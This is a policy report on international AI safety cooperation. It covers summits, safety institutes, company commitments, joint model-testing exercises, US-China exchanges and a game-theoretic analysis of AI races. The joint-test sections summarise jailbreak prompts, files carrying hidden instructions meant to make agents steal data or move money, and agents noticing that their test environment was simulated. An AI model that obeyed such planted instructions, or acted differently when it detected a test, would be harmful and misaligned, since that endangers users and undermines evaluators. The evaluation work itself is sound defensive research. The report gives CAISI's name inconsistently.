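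In Washington, most of the institute's work also had a domestic origin. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in the same week as the Bletchley summit, gave the Commerce Department new responsibilities. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) explained that the institute would support those responsibilities, for example by developing standards for testing models. Someone in the department would have had to do this work even without the summit. But the department also noted that its announcement coincided with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to the summit, and it promised to work with the British institute. The summit probably influenced the institute's name and timing more than its work.

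The partnership between the two institutes is easier to attribute to a summit. When the two governments signed it in 2024, Raimondo called it the culmination of a commitment she had made at Bletchley (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). Officials tend to credit the summits they attended, so her account deserves some caution. Still, a purely domestic programme would not have needed an agreement with a foreign testing body.

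### The institutes that followed

International influence is more plausible for the countries that set up institutes later. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* recounts that the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada set up theirs after the British and Americans. South Korea promised one at the summit it hosted, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes the plan for a global network of institutes that Raimondo announced at the same summit. The network held its first conference in San Francisco that November, with Kenya among the participants.

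Few of these countries had a frontier developer to test. Their governments had other reasons to want expertise, since their citizens use foreign models. A network of institutes gave them one more, because a country that wants to take part needs experts to send. Some of them might have copied Britain and the United States without any summit. In that case the idea would still have come from abroad, but the summits would deserve less credit.

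The institutes have also outlasted the politics that produced them. The American institute survived the end of the executive order it was meant to serve, although the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In his China Focus essay, Li sees the American renaming as a real change of direction, because "safety" suggests a danger that countries share, while "security" suggests an advantage that one country can hold over the others.

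This is partly right, but the work continued. CAISI and AISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in 2026, well after both had changed their names. Their connection began at Bletchley and continued under an American government that had rejected much of what the summit stood for.

The summits could not protect CAISI from its own government. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Even so, a foreign government that relies on CAISI's results has to consider that the White House may interrupt them.

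### China's counterpart

China's AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest case of a body created because of international engagement. By early 2025 the other AI safety institutes had been meeting and testing models together for over a year, and they had formed their network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published days before the Paris summit, presents the new association as an attempt to take part in their work. The association's founders launched it on the sidelines of the summit.

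The most detailed history is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It traces the association back to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. For years this was a minor concern in Chinese policy. In 2023, senior figures from China's AI community attended the Bletchley summit and signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. This helped make the subject respectable in Beijing, though it remained secondary to economic growth. After Britain and the United States founded institutes, a group with good connections abroad began designing a Chinese equivalent to suit the domestic political system.

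The association's leading members were already influential. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The association gave them a formal platform to speak for China abroad.

But it added little to China's ability to test models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had already found several Chinese organisations linked to the government that did similar work to the British and American institutes. A later note in its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* points out that most of CnAISDA's members were already in that study. These members would very likely have continued their testing without the association. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of some of these evaluations is unclear.

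The association has no secretariat or executive body, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, and its listed address and phone number are those of Tsinghua University. It does not test models, and it cannot require a Chinese company to do anything. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wants a role in global discussions. This arrangement lets China attend as an equal without imposing requirements on its own developers.

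The association could still matter if its members persuade top leaders. In July 2026 Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, says it contained his first known reference to the loss of control over AI specifically. He also called for new laws, risk monitoring systems and emergency response mechanisms. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

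The timing could mean that China's safety experts are being heard, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's own models lagged behind. Now that these models are close to the frontier, the problem is more pressing, and a government that wants to lead abroad has to address it. Arcesati doubts that Xi's worries are the same as those of the international safety community. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

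### The companies' promises

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit explaining how it would measure and manage severe risks. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, asks for three main things:

- The company defines thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them.
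- It checks its models against the thresholds, before release and, as appropriate, during training.
- If it cannot keep the risk below a threshold, it does not develop or release the model at all.

The last promise is stronger than anything the American government can currently order under the voluntary process of June 2026. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may also withhold commercially sensitive details. No government can punish a company for breaking the commitments.

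Some companies, including the leading developers, had adopted such policies before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the first of them to September 2023, eight months before the summit. The coming Bletchley summit may have encouraged the companies, as its planning was well under way by then. Pressure at home had also encouraged them, as Raimondo had helped to secure voluntary safety commitments from leading American companies in July 2023.

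Seoul probably made more difference to companies that had not been part of these discussions. Seven of the sixteen signatories had not taken part in the Bletchley statement on testing: IBM, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. Four more joined later. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

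*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article from autumn 2025, concludes that compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. This matters because one of those signatories, Z.ai, later released GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model.

In December 2024 a group of Chinese developers signed their own safety commitments, organised by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies restated them under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek, then the best-known Chinese developer, was missing from this second round.

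The Chinese commitments came after Seoul, and the new version moved closer to international concerns. This suggests that foreign practice influenced the commitments, but it does not show that they changed any model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, provides better evidence of a change in practice. It published its own plan for reducing risks and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, which AI Frontiers describes as building on best practices from around the world. This goes further than signing a pledge, although no law obliges the laboratory to continue.

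### Who gained a voice

States without leading AI developers gained seats, mostly in the larger and less practical meetings. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which described the dangers of AI, and signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Inflection AI, a small American start-up, took part in the statement on testing, but 18 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including Brazil, India and Kenya, did not.

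The United Nations treats states more equally, which helps explain why China prefers it and the Trump administration does not. In the General Assembly, a country with no data centres has the same vote as the United States. The vote on the scientific panel showed that a majority there can create a body over American objections, but the majority cannot make OpenAI answer the panel's questions.

China's new organisation makes a similar appeal to countries that feel excluded. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks its offers matter to governments without a frontier laboratory, which includes most of the world. She also doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its own political preferences. A developing country could well gain training, cheap models or computing power from membership, but nothing published so far suggests that it would gain any say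 over how Chinese developers test their models.

Scientists have done better. At Bletchley the countries agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An advisory panel with representatives from the participating countries supports him, and the secretariat is based in the British institute. The report cannot recommend policies, and neither can the UN panel. This restriction makes it easier for governments that disagree to accept both, but leaves them free to ignore the findings.

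Researchers have more direct influence when a government hires them. Jade Leung, who had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute. Li's essay treats such moves as the most natural way for ideas from international research to reach policy. This route depends on a few well-connected people, but someone who chooses which tests an institute runs has a kind of influence that a speaker at a summit lacks.

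Large companies needed the summits least because they already had access to their own governments, though the meetings also gave them an international audience. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. That same month, they signed the White House accord with President Trump, which is also voluntary but will probably affect their companies more.

Civil society gained the least. The Seoul Declaration includes a promise to involve a wide range of groups, but the companies' commitments only require a developer to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models, so a developer could comply by explaining that they take no part. In a 2025 appeal known as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state asked the United Nations to set binding limits on AI, but no such limits exist.

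### From a seat to a rule

Much of the binding law on AI predates the summits or has other origins. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. China's rules on generative AI took effect three months before Bletchley and had domestic aims. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit and founded the first institute, still has no statute on frontier models. This supports Sheehan's view that the most important decisions will be made within countries rather than between them.

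California's SB 53 is the most promising counterexample. Its requirement to publish a safety framework closely resembles what companies had promised in Seoul. But the leading developers, most of them based in California, had begun publishing such frameworks before Seoul, so legislators could have taken the idea directly from companies in their own state. At most, the summit helped make a practice of a few firms seem normal to legislators.

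Australia is a better test, because its government took part in the summits from the beginning. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul Declaration in 2024, and signed the ministers' statement, which recognises governments' role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. Yet in April 2026 it still relied mainly on existing laws, and it promised binding rules only after the Medicare breach.

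Two and a half years of declarations may have affected what Australia could do once it reached that point, although they had not brought it there. The leaders in Seoul had promised to support creating safety institutes. Australia had one by the time the breach became public, and it will help evaluate models under the planned law.

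## What information do countries exchange, and does it change decisions?

An institute that tests AI models can learn from foreign institutes as well as from developers, if their governments are willing to share. By 2026, nine countries and the European Union belonged to the international network of institutes, and American and Chinese researchers were meeting outside it. Some of what they exchange is published science, which is easy to share, but governments have good reasons to keep other findings secret.

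### Five kinds of information

| Kind | What the recipient gains | What the sender may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings on risk | A better idea of which dangers are real and how strong the evidence is | Little, if the research is already public |
| Test methods | A way to measure the same ability, with fewer mistakes | Test questions, and techniques that bring out a model's best performance |
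| Test results on particular models | Knowledge of what a foreign model can do, perhaps before it spreads | How far its own developers have got, and weaknesses that others could exploit |
| Reports of incidents | Time to look for the same fault at home | An unrepaired flaw, or evidence for a lawsuit |
| Details of safeguards | Protection that it doesn't have to invent | Hints on how to get round the safeguard |

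Test questions lose value once they circulate, because a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, which makes the model's score a poor measure of its ability. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes how NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, tests models on hidden data to prevent this. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also worked with Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions that Scale keeps away from models. The questions cover knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. A government could share scores like these without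 sharing the questions, but the recipient would have to trust them.

Rivals have shared safeguards before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Many AI safeguards are harder to explain without revealing sensitive information. If a filter blocks questions about pathogens, a full description of what triggers it also shows an attacker what to avoid.

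Incident reports need not always go through diplomats. Castro suggests that when a model does something unsafe, such as producing malicious code, researchers could document the event and compare it with others through technical channels. This would work best for faults that researchers can reproduce. It would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because only OpenAI had the records.

### What the joint tests found

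Members of the network have shared test methods by trying them together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, using software that the British and Singaporeans had developed. Two larger exercises followed in 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated all or some of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third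 model, and then people at the institutes, judged whether the answers were acceptable.

The safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. Human judges accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's, and the results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Jailbreaking was the most common weakness. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other.

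The AI judge was a bigger problem, disagreeing with the human judges on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Most often, it had accepted an answer that gave harmful information after a warning. In one case, the user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The AI judge passed the reply because it contained a caution, but the human judge failed it because the detailed instructions seemed to encourage the test. An institute that relied on this AI judge alone could easily overrate a model's safety.

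The exercise also showed that a shared test may not measure the same thing everywhere. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

In July 2025 the network tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for carrying them out. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to steal data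 or send the user's money to a stranger.

The larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These figures are much lower than in the earlier exercise, but they reflect more than dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated, which makes its behaviour a poorer guide to how it would act in the real world.

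The testers used two AI judges this time, which disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless. Seah and colleagues say they were less concerned with scores than with finding out what goes wrong when institutes test agents. The exercise was useful for that purpose, because it showed that institutes planning to automate such tests still need people to check the results.

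Members did not all gain the same skills. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles of all ten institutes and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya progressed from judging answers in Kiswahili to writing its own fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. Institutes that do not run the models themselves learn how a model behaves in their languages, but they may be unable to repeat the test on the next model.

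Joint testing may also have slowed. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after it. The network has continued, and the UK took over as coordinator in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) hosts a best practice document from the network on its website. China is still not a member, so the network tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute.

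### Exchanges that include China

Chinese experts take part mainly in exchanges about scientific findings. The broadest of these is the International AI Safety Report, the research review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim edition of May 2024 as a joint effort by 30 countries, including the United States and China, with the European Union and the United Nations. They credit 17 authors, led by Yoshua Bengio, for that edition and 31 authors for the full 2025 edition.

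The report has given experts in rival countries some common terms. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the report's three categories of risk (misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks) to propose an agenda for official talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse the most promising subject for early cooperation and places effects on children and employment under systemic risks. None of the categories covers what armed forces deliberately do to each other, which is one of the main reasons the two countries distrust each other. Leaving it out probably makes the list easier for both to accept.

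The Singapore Consensus, published in mid-2025, sets out priorities for AI safety research. It came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted that April. According to Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus, 88 people from 11 countries signed it, including Chinese researchers. A government could use such a document to decide which research to fund, but it would be less helpful to a regulator deciding whether a particular model was safe to release.

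Much of the remaining contact takes place in track two dialogues, which are talks on policy between experts who do not represent their governments. Li describes two long-running series:

- The Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Private foundations pay for them. The two institutions have also written a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of the same terms, which they last updated in January 2026.
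- The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists five times since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including replicating itself without human help and assisting in the development of weapons. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems.

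The Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues, also sent researchers to Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March 2026. They and their Chinese counterparts compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination. A country's rules are often harder to follow from abroad than a scientific paper, and such a meeting can clear up misunderstandings about them. But the participants could not speak for their governments, and they presumably had no access to either government's unpublished test results.

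Li believes that research cooperation between the two countries intensified after Trump returned to office, even as official cooperation collapsed. But Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers had increasingly limited opportunities for direct contact, and that they need to be able to attend talks without worrying about future travel.

Li and Xiao may both be right, since Li mostly counts organised dialogues and joint documents, while Xiao writes about ordinary contact between scientists. Li has also held research posts at Fudan's development institute, so he has some reason to think well of these exchanges. Bucknall and colleagues can't resolve the disagreement with their data, which exclude 2023 and 2024 as incomplete. From 2017 to 2022, China was the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most of the American work had no foreign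 author.

### From information to decisions

Li admits that research from these dialogues rarely reaches policymakers. In the United States, the experts who attend them have little contact with the think tanks that brief Congress on competition with China. For instance, there is no procedure for passing the definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to NIST. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Western researchers wonder whether they are hearing a scientist's own opinion. Li gives no example of a national rule, a government test or a release that changed because of one of these exchanges.

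Earlier joint tests led the institutes to change later ones. After February 2025, they added a second AI judge and translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task. To reduce the influence of the AI verdicts, they also kept them off the main sheet where people recorded their own judgements, although people could still consult them. These improvements in method would matter more if institutes also adopted them in the tests they run for their own governments, but the reports on the joint exercises do not record whether they have.

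The exercises were a poor way to influence a release. Anyone could already download Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and Vij and colleagues do not say which model received which score. Seah and colleagues do not name the models at all. Anonymity probably makes it easier for institutes to publish their mistakes, but regulators can't use the results to demand changes from a particular developer.

Testing before release is more promising because the developer can still fix any faults. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its deployment and published their report in December 2024. But neither institute could have stopped the release, so OpenAI would have decided what to do about anything they found.

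The European Union may have the best chance of turning shared methods into binding decisions. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents in July 2025. The office also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so if a joint exercise taught its staff to recognise a dangerous agent, they could act without persuading another agency.

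Warnings can change decisions much faster than scientific cooperation does. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude. The warning was meant for Chinese users, and Xiao presents it as one of several hostile steps by both sides. A private warning to Anthropic or the US government might have led to a repair that protected users everywhere, but Beijing would have had to trust the Americans to fix the flaw rather than exploit or conceal it.

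### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues try to work out which technical research rivals can share safely. They ask whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI systems in the world, whether it would help a rival more than the country sharing its work, whether it would expose other national secrets, and whether it would give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They then rate four areas of research on each question:

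| Area of research | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

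They conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not rule out the latter two. Verification means checking claims a party has already made, so in principle it can be done without revealing anything new about how to build AI. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and usually record what experts in both countries already know.

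Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although each partner would be more likely to notice what the other was doing on a shared system than on a private one. Evaluations are sensitive when they require expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, but much less so when they measure how often a model produces false or biased statements.

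Bucknall and colleagues do not examine the benefits of cooperation in each area, so cooperation might achieve very little in an area they rate as low-risk. Their ratings also rest on judgement, and no author lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues of this kind. Chinese officials might rate the risks differently, especially for research that would bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

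#### An easy case: shared test protocols

American and Chinese institutes could agree to run each test of an AI agent several times, have people check a sample of the AI judge's decisions, and define failure in advance. These rules are close to the published lessons of the network's joint exercises. They would not help a developer build a stronger model, and neither side would have to show the other its models or secret test questions.

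The risks are therefore very low. Bucknall and colleagues do point out that governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries, but two institutes could guard against this by keeping the rules voluntary and leaving out requirements for particular products.

The benefit is less certain, because institutes in the network followed the same written guidance and still struggled to agree on borderline answers. Written rules would be a good start, but American and Chinese testers would probably need to try them on the same material before either side could rely on the other's results. They could do this with an open-weight model and harmless questions. MacCarthy and Schonander would make testing protocols a central part of the official talks, which seems a sensible place to begin.

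#### A hard case: evidence of a dangerous ability

Now suppose an American institute discovers that an unreleased American model can break into a common type of industrial control system. A warning might allow Chinese engineers to protect factories and power stations before criminals get hold of a similar model. How much Washington gives away depends on what it includes:

- A general warning that such attacks will soon be possible reveals something about how far American developers have got, but not how they did it.
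- A score on a detailed test gives Chinese developers a target to aim for.
- The prompts and tools that brought out the ability might work on Chinese models as well. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks and later became part of how some reasoning models work.
- Access to the model would let Chinese experts confirm the finding, but it would also let them study the model for other purposes or look for ways to compromise it.

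A general warning is the safest of these for Washington, but Beijing would find it hard to tell whether the threat was real. It might suspect an attempt to make it waste money or shut down important equipment. If the model has found a specific flaw in widely used software, Washington could partly solve this problem by reporting the flaw, which Chinese engineers could check and repair without knowing anything about the model. American intelligence agencies could then no longer use the flaw against systems that the Chinese had repaired, but that loss would often be worth accepting if the flaw also threatened American hospitals or power stations.

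Castro also proposes joint exercises in which researchers from both countries try to make advanced models do harmful things. He would strictly protect intellectual property, and he believes the work requires technical competence and coordination rather than trust. That is too optimistic for closed models, because the developer has to agree to give the researchers access. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and they would keep access to American models off the agenda.

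The British and American institutes did not need Moonshot's permission to evaluate Kimi K3 because it is an open-weight model, and Chinese institutes can test it too. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so exchanging results on released models would give Beijing more new information than Washington. That makes a fair exchange harder to arrange. China could offer findings on models that its companies have not yet released, but that would expose those companies' secrets, which are the same kind that Washington wants to protect.

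### Does safety research also make AI more capable?

Some opponents of cooperation worry that research intended to make AI safer will also make it more powerful. They are right about some techniques. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a method that can improve both safety and performance. Giving a rival such a method before it was public could help the rival catch up.

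But the worry applies to some safety topics more than others. A shared definition of an incident or a rule about how often to repeat a test does not make a model better at programming. Many of the more useful techniques are also public. The advice to ask models to think step by step, for example, appeared in a published paper, so leaving it out of official talks would not keep it from anyone.

Objections to cooperation also depend on what the opponent wants to prevent. If shared research helps American and Chinese developers equally, it does not reduce the American lead, although the United States loses the chance to benefit alone. Someone who fears faster AI progress everywhere has a reason to object even to equal gains. But as Bucknall and colleagues note, that can also be a reason for one country not to do the research on its own, so it is not an argument against cooperation in particular.

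The objection is most convincing for techniques that make a system reliable enough to use in new ways. An army might hold back an autonomous system because it often fails to follow orders, and a better training method could lead the army to deploy it. MacCarthy and Schonander would include such alignment methods in the exchange of best practices, along with techniques for keeping models inside secure test environments. I would share the techniques for test environments first. A more secure environment protects outsiders from accidents like the Medicare breach without making the model more useful, although it might encourage developers to run experiments they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

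## Why do rivals race even when both fear the result?

Many objections to sharing information with China assume that it is in a race with the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet both governments think the technology dangerous enough to hold official talks about it. Two ideas from international relations help explain why states take part in a race they fear.

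### The security dilemma and relative gains

No world government can enforce a promise between great powers, so each has to provide for its own defence. But the steps one state takes to protect itself often threaten its rival. When the rival responds, its response seems to confirm the first state's original fear. This cycle, called a security dilemma, can happen even if neither state wants a conflict.

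Rivals can also race when the threat is not real. The United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

AI is especially likely to create such fears because the same system can be used for both defence and attack. A government whose companies have no access to Claude Mythos, for example, may see it as a tool for breaking into their systems. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so a cautious government may assume the worst about what its rival is holding back.

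States may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. An agreement that would make both countries safer could still fail if one fears that the other would benefit more and later use the advantage against it.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or restrain their AI development. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real stakes.

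Before any disaster, each state gets 6 if both make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. A disaster would cost each state D. Its probability is 0 if both restrain, 0.3 if one races and 0.4 if both race. A state's expected payoff is what it gets before any disaster, minus D times the probability of one:

| Cost of a disaster | Both restrain | This state races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
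|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any D | 6 | 10 − 0.3D | 2 − 0.3D | 6 − 0.4D |
| D = 5 | 6 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D = 20 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| D = 50 | 6 | −5 | −13 | −14 |

When D = 5, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains, the state gets 8.5 by racing and 6 by restraining. If the rival races, the state gets 4 by racing and 0.5 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both restrained. A promise to restrain achieves little, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

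The earlier *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes this view to supporters of a race and disputes it. It argues that these supporters may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

At D = 20, each state prefers to match the other. Racing against a restrained rival now yields only 4, less than the 6 from joint restraint, but restraining alone is still the worst outcome. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, a state expects 10p − 4 from restraint and 6p − 2 from racing, so it does better by restraining if p is more than one half.

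At D = 50, a state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Even if the rival is already racing, the state gets −13 by holding back and −14 by joining in, because joining in would make a disaster more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

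The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when D passes about 13, and when D passes 40, restraint becomes the better choice in every case.

### What talks can and cannot change

Talks can change what each government believes about D. In the stag hunt, restraint is the better choice if p is at least 20/D − 0.5. A state that puts D at 16 must be 75 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint, while one that puts D at 25 needs only 30 per cent confidence. Shared research on the risks could therefore make cooperation easier even if neither side becomes more trustworthy.

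But both states have to be persuaded. If one believes D is 20 and the other believes it is 5, the second will race, and the first will race in response. Each state also has a motive to exaggerate the danger, because a frightened rival might slow down. Evidence that the rival can check for itself is therefore more convincing than a warning.

Talks can also change p, the belief about what the rival will do. Rendall and colleagues think many Americans are wrong about this. They see little sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government treats their work as urgent. Washington has not consistently acted as if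 it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

This is compatible with Sheehan's description of an accelerating race, because a country can compete hard for better models and customers without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is doing so.

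Talks alone cannot change the value of winning. In the example, a lone racer gains 4 over its payoff when both restrain, and its rival loses 4. If winning were twice as valuable, both figures would be 8, and the stag hunt at D = 20 would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Each side would then do better by racing, even if it fully trusted the other to hold back.

The governments would have to trade something of value to change the prize. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes sustain itself because both states are better off keeping it.

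Fear of disaster is less likely to outweigh the prize when states care about relative gains. A disaster harms both states equally, so it does not change the gap between them. A state that cared only about this gap would race whatever the value of D. If each state instead counted a point gained by its rival as half a point lost, the thresholds would still rise from about 13 and 40 to 40 and 120.

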